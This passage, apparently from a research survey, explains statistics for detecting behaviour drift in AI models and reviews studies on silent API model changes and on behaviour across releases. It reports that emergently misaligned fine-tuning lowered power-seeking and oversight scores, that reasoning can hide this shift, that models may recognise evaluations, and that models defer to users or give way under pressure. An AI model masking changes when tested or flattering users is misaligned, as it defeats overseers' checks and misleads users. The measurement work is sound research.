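By the usual 5% standard, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 times the standard error. When nothing has changed, about one comparison in 20 will still pass that test. Wang applies the formula to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, the standard error is nearly 6 points, so a difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant.

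The formula ignores the fact that both waves use the same questions. Some questions are hard for almost any model and others are easy, and comparing the two answers to each question removes that shared variation. If r is the correlation between the two waves' scores across questions, the standard error becomes

SE(paired) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 · r · SE₁ · SE₂ )

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two waves. When these are equal and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance, which is as good as doubling the number of questions. On HumanEval, Wang estimates that pairing lowers the detectable difference from 11 points to 8. Averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

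Adding paraphrases reduces noise much less than adding new questions. A model that misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand its paraphrases too, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If each question has m paraphrases whose scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for the same number of independent questions. With six paraphrases per question and a correlation of 0.4, the variance is three times as large, so 180 prompts give an average only as precise as 60 independent questions would.

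The same problem arises whenever questions share material. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one that treated every question as independent. The usual remedy is to treat each group of related questions as one unit. When a test includes paraphrases, researchers draw questions at random, each with all its paraphrases, and recalculate the difference. They repeat this thousands of times to see how much the difference varies.

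### How many answers a rare behaviour needs

Power is the chance that a study will detect a change that really happened. For 80% power at the 5% level, each wave needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent answers. Kaplan considers a model whose rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.0129 / 0.000025, or about 4,000 answers per wave. A researcher would then expect about 16 harmful answers in the first wave and 36 in the second. With 500 answers per wave, the expected numbers would be two and four or five, a gap that chance could easily produce.

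These have to be independent answers. In Kaplan's data, the correlation among paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three, which would raise the requirement to as many as 12,000 answers. He also points out that one well-known test of whether fine-tuning makes models broadly harmful uses only eight questions, so it has only eight independent units no matter how many replies a researcher collects.

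### Many topics, many waves

A monitoring project runs many tests, so false alarms add up. If researchers test 200 topics every week at the 5% level and nothing ever changes, they should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a week, or about 520 a year. The average is the same if the topics tend to move together, but the alarms will then come in clusters. AI Watchman's 52 categories, tested weekly at the same threshold, would produce about 135 false alarms a year for each model.

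The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 200 topics, each test uses a 0.025% threshold, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a given week at or below 5%. Over a year, there could still be two or three weeks with a false alarm. To keep the chance below 5% for the whole year, the researchers would have to divide by all 10,400 tests. Stricter thresholds make real changes harder to detect, so keeping 80% power requires more answers. The weekly correction needs about 2.6 times as many as a single test at the 5% level, and the yearly one about 3.7 times as many.

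A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It uses each topic's p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. The researchers rank the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no greater than 5% × rank/200. They then flag that topic and every topic ranked before it. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the flagged topics will be false alarms. This method suits researchers who expect several real changes and can follow up each flagged topic.

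Another option is to retest every flagged topic with a new sample on the same day. If a second test at the 5% level has to confirm each alarm, the 520 false alarms fall to about 26, and the retests require only a few extra questions.

Repeatedly testing a single measure causes the same problem. Li simulated a common industry practice, in which a team retests a moving average at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

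He recommends a test that works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes part of it on each new observation, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20, however many bets are made. Researchers can therefore check the total after every observation and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole study. Li's own version allowed a 10% risk and raised false alarms in about 3% of the unchanged runs.

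### An instrument tested on known changes

Kaplan has made the most thorough attempt so far to measure how precise a test for drift is. He used two small open-weight models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no reasoning phase. He gave them three batteries:

| Battery | What counts as the aligned (desired) answer | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Declining resources, access or influence that the task does not need | 30 questions, six paraphrases each |
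| Oversight | Accepting being stopped or modified | 30 questions, six paraphrases each |
| Harmful requests | Refusing | 35 questions from the HarmBench benchmark |

Kaplan chose the first two after a preliminary run that covered seven kinds of behaviour. In that run, harmful training lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points but barely moved the overall score, which alone would not have revealed the change. He then wrote new questions for both batteries so that he would not test the effect on the items that had suggested it.

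Kaplan began with a null test, comparing two samples from an unchanged model for each of 40 combinations of model, training and settings. Chen and colleagues had done something similar when they ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice. On self-interest, Kaplan's two samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which is what chance predicts. It did so in one case on oversight and in none on harmful requests.

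Next he worked out where the noise came from. The scorer, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies. In the self-interest comparisons, the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability. Adding questions would therefore improve precision far more than using a better scorer.

Kaplan created changes of known strength to see whether the batteries could detect a real change. He fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. His baseline was the same model fine-tuned on correct answers only, because fine-tuning has effects of its own. With Qwen's reasoning switched off, fine-tuning on correct answers alone lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests by 31 percentage points.

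The table shows how far each model's rate of aligned answers on self-interest moved from that baseline, in percentage points, and how often Qwen gave harmful answers to new medical questions:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
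| Self-interest, Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

When Qwen reasoned before answering, it seemed unaffected until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced replies that had already shifted by 30 points when 75% were harmful. Training had changed the model, but reasoning kept the change out of its replies. Measurements of Qwen's internal activity support this, since at 75% the signal associated with power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to the level it reached when all the training answers were harmful.

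A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate experiment at 75% harmful, the gap from the baseline was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of meaningless filler also seemed to hide part of the shift, though Kaplan is less certain of that.

The reasoning setting is therefore part of the measurement in a study over time. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, which could change the answers without any change to the weights. A similar adjustment could reveal a tendency that earlier waves of a study had missed, and a researcher who had not recorded the setting might mistakenly attribute the tendency to a new model.

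Kaplan also reports how large a change could have gone undetected. He takes the 90% confidence interval for a difference and finds the smallest range centered on zero that contains it. For Qwen with reasoning at 75% harmful, the interval runs from −2.9 to +0.9, which rules out a shift of more than about 3 points in either direction. For Qwen without reasoning at 25% harmful, it runs from −9.2 to +0.3. The battery detected no change in either case, but in the second it could have missed a shift of 9 points.

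The smallest change that a battery can detect 80% of the time also depends on the model. On the self-interest battery, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning, which varied little because it gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time. It was roughly 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. On the harmful-requests battery, which is shorter, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points.

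### What the instrument cannot see

The 90% threshold is approximate. Kaplan tested no share between 75% and 90%, and he trained each model only once at 90%. He also ran some of the versions he compared on different rented servers, and the unmodified Qwen's score varied by up to 3 points between servers. When the model ran out of tokens before answering, he discarded the attempt and asked again. In a later experiment he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens, and a shift of about 4 points appeared at 75%. So reasoning hid most of the change, but probably not all of it.

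The study covers two small models and two training topics (the second was financial advice), and it uses only chat conversations. All the drift came from deliberate fine-tuning, and Kaplan did not test closed models or providers' updates. He could hold the weights fixed, switch reasoning on and off, and build a matched baseline. People who study a hosted model usually can't do all of that, so his precision figures are closer to a best case than to a typical result for them.

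A harder problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being evaluated. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Two AI judges gave Kaplan's own questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. However, the self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others. Qwen's reasoning mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of prompts, when Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the conversation before each question. Its answers did not shift in that condition. These results offer some reassurance about accidental drift but little evidence about a model that hides a change on purpose,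 which Kaplan did not test.

If a new snapshot is better than the previous one at recognising tests, and behaves more carefully when it recognises one, its scores will improve even if its behaviour with ordinary users stays the same. A null test would not reveal this, because both samples come from the same snapshot, which would recognise the test equally well both times.

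## How can an outsider detect a change nobody announced?

Kaplan's batteries measure chosen kinds of behaviour, so they can miss a change in anything else. An outsider who suspects a silent update can start with a broader question: does the endpoint still give the same answers with the same probabilities? Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put this as a statistical problem. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the endpoint answers prompt x with text y in the first wave, and Q(y | x) the same probability in the second. The test has to choose between

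H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the battery and every answer y

H₁: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x) for at least one prompt and answer

Outsiders cannot see P or Q, only samples of answers.

An unannounced change is hard to detect because a model can give so many different answers. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows more than 10²⁵⁵ different answers of 50 tokens. Two samples from an unchanged model may share no answers, so counting identical answers does little to show whether the model has changed. Researchers therefore reduce each answer to something simpler, and the four main methods differ in what they keep.

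### Repeating a benchmark

The oldest method records only whether each answer was right, as Chen and colleagues mostly did with GPT-4. Chauvin and colleagues built a version that is cheap to run as a baseline for their own method. They asked a model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, ten times each, and calculated the share of correct answers to each question. To compare two samples, they took the absolute difference in that share for each question and averaged the differences. This average detects gains and losses that cancel out in an overall score, as some of GPT-4's did on the medical licensing questions.

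Benchmark results are meaningful to users, but cost is a drawback. DailyBench, a project by Jacob Phillips, ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

A benchmark score can also stay nearly the same when the model behind it changes drastically. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) suspected one reseller of serving Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, under the name GPT-4o-mini. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9%. Anyone who tracked only that score could have missed a switch to another company's model. The gap was clear on competition mathematics, where the two models scored 14.4% and 3.3%.

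### Comparing samples of text

Gao and colleagues' method, Model Equality Testing, does not require correct answers to compare against. In their main experiments, they asked a model to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages at a temperature of 1, collecting about ten continuations of up to 50 tokens for each. They then measured the similarity between two continuations of the same passage by counting the positions where both had the same token.

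The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages:

MMD = (similarity within wave 1) + (similarity within wave 2) − 2 × (similarity between waves)

Suppose two answers from the same wave match at 12 positions on average. If the model has not changed, answers from different waves should also match at about 12, and the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If answers from different waves match at only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. A researcher can test whether chance could produce a result that large by shuffling the answers between the waves many times and recalculating the result each time.

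Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had quantized or watermarked, and it had a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. The test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. This worked even when the training data was code and the test prompts were encyclopaedia text, which suggests that fine-tuning on one subject affects answers on others.

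The same calculation can compare a service with a trusted copy of the model. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints offering Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies, with the weights Meta had published. They flagged 11 as different, and each audit cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and all of Together AI's passed. Liang, a co-author of the paper, is a co-founder of Together AI, though the paper states that the company did not see the results before publication.

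### Tracking log probabilities

A sampled token shows only which option the software picked. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain far more information. Chauvin and colleagues reached 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, and 23% of the endpoints returned log probabilities.

The method is to send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 candidates that the API lists. This is repeated N times in each period. Because the list can vary, a token may be missing from a response. It is then assigned the lowest log probability listed in that response, since its own cannot be higher.

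For each token i, they average its log probability over the first period, ā₁(i), and over the second, ā₂(i). With n tokens in all, the test statistic is the average gap:

S = (1/n) × Σ | ā₁(i) − ā₂(i) |

Here is an invented example with two tokens and four requests on each of two days:

| Day | Token A | Average | Token B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 |
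| Friday | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −0.60 | −1.05, −1.03, −1.07, −1.05 | −1.05 |

The gaps are 0.10 and 0.15, so S = 0.125. If nothing had changed, the labels "Monday" and "Friday" would be arbitrary, and other ways of dividing the eight responses into two groups of four would often give an S just as large. Of the 70 possible divisions, only the real one and the same one with the labels swapped reach 0.125, because swapping one Monday response for a Friday one roughly halves S. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, and the difference is significant at the 5% level.

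With larger samples there are too many divisions to try, so the researchers draw B random ones. The p-value is the share of them that give a statistic at least as large as the real one:

p = (number of shuffles with S⁽ᵇ⁾ ≥ S) / B

In the example, token A's probability fell from about 61% to 55%. A researcher who had only sampled tokens would need more than 1,100 answers per wave to detect that fall with 80% power. Eight requests are enough here because each returns the probability itself, with only a little noise from rounding and shared computing.

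### How small a change each method finds

Comparing detection methods fairly requires knowing which models changed and by how much. Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark for this, TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of any open-weight model. Some are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others have a share of their weights removed, from 1 in 1,024 up to all of them, or have random noise added to every weight. They applied TinyChange to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, which gave 290 altered versions.

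They ran each method 1,000 times to compare two samples from the same original model, for each original, and 1,000 times to compare each altered version with its original. For log-probability tracking, they mixed their prompts with real users' requests so that the batches on the server varied as they would in a commercial service. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a comparison with a changed model scores higher than a comparison with an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

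| Method | AUC | Smallest share of removed weights it reliably detected | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra benchmark | 0.878 | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 1 in 2 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 1 in 1,024 | $0.14 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one answer per prompt every hour. Each test in the comparison used ten answers per prompt from each side, so collecting one side's sample at that rate would take ten hours.

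The 95% confidence intervals for log-probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra benchmark (0.802 to 0.944) overlap, so neither is clearly better by overall AUC. Log-probability tracking is cheaper and better at detecting the smallest changes, down to a single step of fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a model through small added matrices. One LoRA step moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one ordinary fine-tuning step.

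TinyChange also leaves out quantization and new system prompts, two of the changes that worry users most. Its largest model is small by commercial standards.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Most APIs return no log probabilities. For these APIs, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", which are prompts for which the model has two almost equally likely first tokens. They call the method border-input tracking, or B3IT.

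Such prompts are useful because of how temperature works. A model gives every token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and their scores differ by d, then at temperature T the software picks the leading one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When two tokens have tied scores, each has a 50% chance. Suppose an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's chance rises to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to produce two answers now almost always produces one. On an ordinary prompt, where one token leads by a wide margin, the same update has no visible effect at low temperature.

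Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for tied prompts and falls to zero for the others. Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding can make close scores equal, and noise from shared servers can tip a near-tie either way.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keep any that produce more than one first token.
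2. Choose five of these border inputs and send each 50 times, to record how often each token appears.
3. At every later check, send each of the five prompts three times.
4. Compare the new tokens with the recorded ones, and average the differences over the five prompts.

For the last step, the researchers compare the two samples using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' frequencies. With three new answers per prompt, this distance averages 0.25 for an unchanged prompt split 50–50 between two tokens. It rises to 0.5 if the model settles on one of the two tokens, and to 1 if it switches to new ones. The researchers don't use the simpler rule of raising an alarm whenever a token appears in only one sample, because with so few new answers it would often raise false alarms. An unchanged 50–50 prompt gives the same token three times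 in a row a quarter of the time, so at least one of five such prompts would do so in about 76% of checks.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing reached only 0.61 at the same cost, even after the researchers improved it by setting the temperature to zero. Reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year.

Border inputs are easy to find on most services. *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* reports at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, using up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint. The method fails where the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the first token the user sees is then not the first the model produced. Chauvin also reports in that paper that many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at temperatures just above it, and he suspects special rules in the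 providers' software. A researcher who changed the temperature from 0 to 0.001 between waves could mistake the effect for a new model.

Border inputs are specific to one model, so the researcher has to search for new ones after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this search by sending every endpoint the same prompts, in rounds of 800 short requests. In controlled trials, the system detected a change of model, version, serving software or numerical precision in the next round. A change of temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 rounds to detect.

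### What monitoring has found

Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities on 189 endpoints at ten providers, sending each endpoint an hourly request for more than four months in 2025. They compared each run of 24 readings with the next 24. Because they could not confirm whether an alarm reflected a real change, they used a strict rule that raised one only when the statistic S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

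An S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The invented example above has an S of 0.125, far below that level. The field results therefore cover only large shifts, not the tiny ones that the method can detect in a laboratory.

Even so, the researchers found 37 suspected changes:

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
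|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. The rate was also higher for the seven companies in the table that host open-weight models, at about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 0.1 for OpenAI and xAI together. OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes. At the average rate for the whole study, they would have shown about six, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. One of the changes on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, did affect an OpenAI model, GPT-4o.

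An open-weight model is stable for a researcher who keeps and runs a copy, but a company that rents out access to one can change how the model runs at any time.

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about changes the researchers had seen. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None confirmed or denied a particular change.

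B3IT's smaller field trial checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met that rule. A fault that the provider fixed within three days would not have counted.

One of the eight cases has outside confirmation. According to Together AI's public change log, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on 29 January 2026 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. Because the company disclosed the switch, it was not a silent update, though the test could not have shown that. Two other alarms were for DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to a newer version on 23 January, and the researchers suspect that the other two companies made a similar switch.

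In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues tracked Kimi K2 at several companies and found that providers can differ greatly in how consistently they serve the same model. They detected no changes at Moonshot, which developed the model, but nearly every round of testing at DeepInfra set off an alarm. If a company spreads requests over different machines and software, its endpoint can look as though it is always changing, and no single date marks when the model changed.

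### Gateways and resellers

Many people use models through a gateway, a company that offers several developers' models through one API. A gateway can change the service even when the developer does not. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten unnamed commercial gateways. They trained a classifier for each model on answers from the developers' own APIs, using features such as correctness, the number of reasoning steps and formatting. Then they collected 275 answers per model from each gateway and counted how many the classifier recognised as coming from the advertised model.

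For GPT-5, it recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's own API. Of the nine gateways that offered the model, five had recognition rates within eight points of that, but three had rates below 50%, the lowest being 13%. For GPT-4o, the rates across gateways ranged from 47% to 95%.

A hidden system prompt that changed the style of every answer could also cause classifier errors, so a score of 48% does not prove that half the requests went to another model. Other signs point to interference at some gateways. In one test, the researchers gave GPT-4o a name and a user's preference early in a conversation and asked for both near the end. The model recalled them in all five runs through OpenAI's API. Through one gateway, it passed the check at turn 24 in one run of five and the check at turn 25 in two. The gateway may have used a weaker model or quietly cut the earlier part of the conversation. Another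 gateway charged $11.09 for work that should have cost $6.81 at its own published prices.

Researchers rely on such services too. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 unofficial resellers, which they call shadow APIs, in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of them with a fingerprinting tool, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. Eleven of the endpoints most closely matched a different model from the one advertised. The tool was right 96% of the time on endpoints whose true model the researchers knew.

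Each study tested the services at one point in time, so neither can show when any of them began to differ from the original. They do show that using a gateway in a study over time adds another company whose decisions can make the record inconsistent.

### Cause, size and importance

An alarm means that the probabilities of a model's answers have changed, which can happen for many reasons. When Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at a provider called Parasail in December 2025, the company explained that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier, which the answers alone could not have revealed. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a test that repeatedly asks a model to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. It costs less than five cents for 250 requests and nearly always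 detects when a different model answers. But they state that it cannot distinguish a different model from an added search tool or another change in the serving system, and for some models even a small change of settings triggered it.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate these causes. A changed setting, such as the temperature, shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model that handles only some requests leaves individual answers that look odd. The auditor uses a trusted copy of the model to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. The auditor then finds the one temperature that best fits the whole batch, which accounts for any general shift, and counts the answers that are still very surprising.

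With 200 requests per audit, the method raised false alarms in no more than 6.9% of audits at any of 26 endpoints serving the advertised model. When a substitute model produced 10% of the answers, the median detection rate across 16 combinations of models and settings was 99%. The method never detected the substitute in one combination, where it was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary settings. The method requires the model's weights, so nobody outside the companies that develop GPT-6 and Claude could use it on those models.

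Partial changes matter because real faults often affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

The strength of an alarm also doesn't show how much the model's behaviour has changed. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints on programming problems and found that their distance measure explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Some pairs produced very different text but were equally bad at programming, because there are many ways to write a wrong program. In Chauvin and colleagues' field study, one alarm at Chutes came from an endpoint whose token names changed while the probabilities stayed the same. They think this was a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text.

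A more worrying problem is that tests can miss a real difference. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash through a reseller they call E. The fingerprinting tool identified the right model, and Model Equality Testing found no difference from Google's own API on mathematics or science questions. But on medical licensing questions, the official model scored 84% and the reseller's version about 37%. Model Equality Testing did detect a difference when the prompts were harmful requests, so the result depended on which prompts the researchers sent.

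The cheapest monitors send a prompt as short as "x" and read one token of output, so they can miss some changes. Such a prompt is unlikely to trigger a safety filter or a web search, and one token cannot show that a provider has made answers shorter. The prompt is also easy to recognise, so a provider that wanted to hide a change could send such requests to the old model. To avoid this, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary users' requests, though they cost more. Providers can also block one-token requests, deliberately or not, for instance by requiring a minimum output length, as OpenAI began to do for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter in September 2025.

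Whether a change matters depends on what people use the model for. Chauvin and colleagues propose their method as a cheap way to decide when to run slower and more expensive tests. For reseller E, those tests would have needed to include medical questions.

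## What changes and what persists from one release to the next?

An alarm from a monitoring system shows that a service changed but reveals little about how. When a provider announces a new release, researchers already know the date of the change. They can ask the old and new versions the same questions and see which behaviors persisted.

New releases change behaviour by more than chance would. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive generations of four open-weight lines: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. It ran five trust-related benchmarks with three prompt templates each, for 180 evaluations in total. The average gap between neighbouring generations was well above what would be expected if the models had not changed. This shows that a score from one generation is a poor guide to the next, but not whether the models became more trustworthy, because the study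 measured the size of each gap and not its direction.

Tapan Parikh, a researcher at Cornell Tech, has compared many more models. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) describes how he writes a battery of tests, freezes it, publishes it and sends it to dozens of models from many developers. A typical test costs about three cents per model. He has since repeated several of the tests on larger sets of models, and some of the first results became weaker.

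### One-word answers

The simplest battery consists of prompts that call for a one-word answer. In the first panel, 44 models answered 31 prompts four times each. When asked to pick any word, 27 of the models answered "serendipity" at least once, and it made up 41% of all answers. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 94% of the time. In the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Grok lines, later releases gave the common answers more often, although the newest flagship models partly reversed this trend.

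Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, extended the test to 105 models and 96 prompts, with eight answers to each. He scored each answer by its surprisal, which measures how unusual it is among the other models' answers to the same prompt:

s(a) = −log₂ [ (c + 1) / (N + V) ]

Here c is the number of times other models gave answer a, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers. "Oak" scores close to 0 bits, while an answer that other models give one time in 16 scores about 4 bits. A model's score is the average over all its answers, so a low score means it usually answers as the others do.

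Across 58 models from six major developers, later releases tended to score lower, but the correlation was weak (−0.27, where −1 would mean that every release scored lower than the one before). Part of the correlation came from comparing models in different price tiers. For example, Gemini's score fell from 2.11 bits for a Pro model to 1.13 for a cheaper Flash model. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which chance could easily produce.

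The developers also moved in different directions. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional. Claude's score fell from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest in the panel, then rose to 1.76 for Fable 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5. However, other recent Claude models stayed low.

### Asking for agreement

Another battery covers 20 choices with no correct answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The model answers yes or no to a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") and to a version with a tag ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). The effect of the tag is

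E = P(yes | "right?") − P(yes | neutral question)

A positive E means the model agrees more often when the user seeks agreement. Parikh tests both names, so any bias the model has toward one of them cancels out.

Across the first 45 models, E ranged from +32 to −32 percentage points. It fell from positive to negative over successive generations, from +4 to −28 for GPT, +7 to −32 for Claude and +16 to −11 for Qwen. Two models released during the study also fitted the trend. Parikh concluded that models were becoming more resistant to bids for agreement.

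In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) then tested 106 models and added two other wordings of the question. Three of the models had been retired before he could test them with one of the new wordings.

| Neutral question | Share answering yes | Average effect of "right?" | Models agreeing significantly less / more | Correlation with release order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | −7.1 points | 35 / 8 | −0.50 |
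| The same, after naming both options | 31% | −1.4 points | 14 / 12 | −0.32 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | −17.0 points | 81 / 0 | −0.11 |

The reversal is clear only with the original wording, and only in five of the six model families. In the sixth, DeepSeek, the effect never changed sign. With the third wording, both old and new models agreed less when the tag was present.

The wording affects how far the tag can shift a model's answers because it changes how often the model says yes without the tag. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes to 24% of the original neutral questions and 4% of the tagged ones. With the third wording, its yes rate fell from 59% to 8%. When the prompt named both options, it said yes to only 2% of neutral questions, so the tag could hardly lower the figure. GPT-3.5 Turbo already said yes to 91% of the original neutral questions, so the tag could raise the figure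 only slightly, which is why the GPT line starts at only +4. When the prompt named both options, the tag raised its agreement by 29 points.

Parikh also replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, in case some models tended to say yes regardless of the question. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the oldest Qwen model in the trend, the effect dropped from +16 to zero. But the effect stayed negative for 48 of the 49 models where it had been clearly negative. The newer models' resistance to the tag is therefore better established than the older models' tendency to agree.

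Even that resistance is narrow. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. Ending the sentence with "maybe?" drew more agreement than ending it with "right?" in 103 of them, old and new. The response to one kind of phrasing changed between generations, but a general tendency to go along with the user persisted.

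### Giving way under pressure

Parikh's conduct test uses scripted conversations in which a user presses the model four times. The user may insist that 5 × 9 = 54, ask for a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take, or want praise for quitting work to day-trade. Of the 38 models tested, the oldest third gave way in 43% of conversations, while those released since mid-2025 gave way in 23%.

In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) enlarged the panel to 60 models from 13 developers, wrote six more scenes, and registered his predictions in advance. Six AI judges labelled each conversation, and their labels for whether the model gave way closely matched his own. On the first three scenes, later models tended to give way less (the correlation between giving way and release date was −0.67). The pattern also held when he compared models only with others from the same developer.

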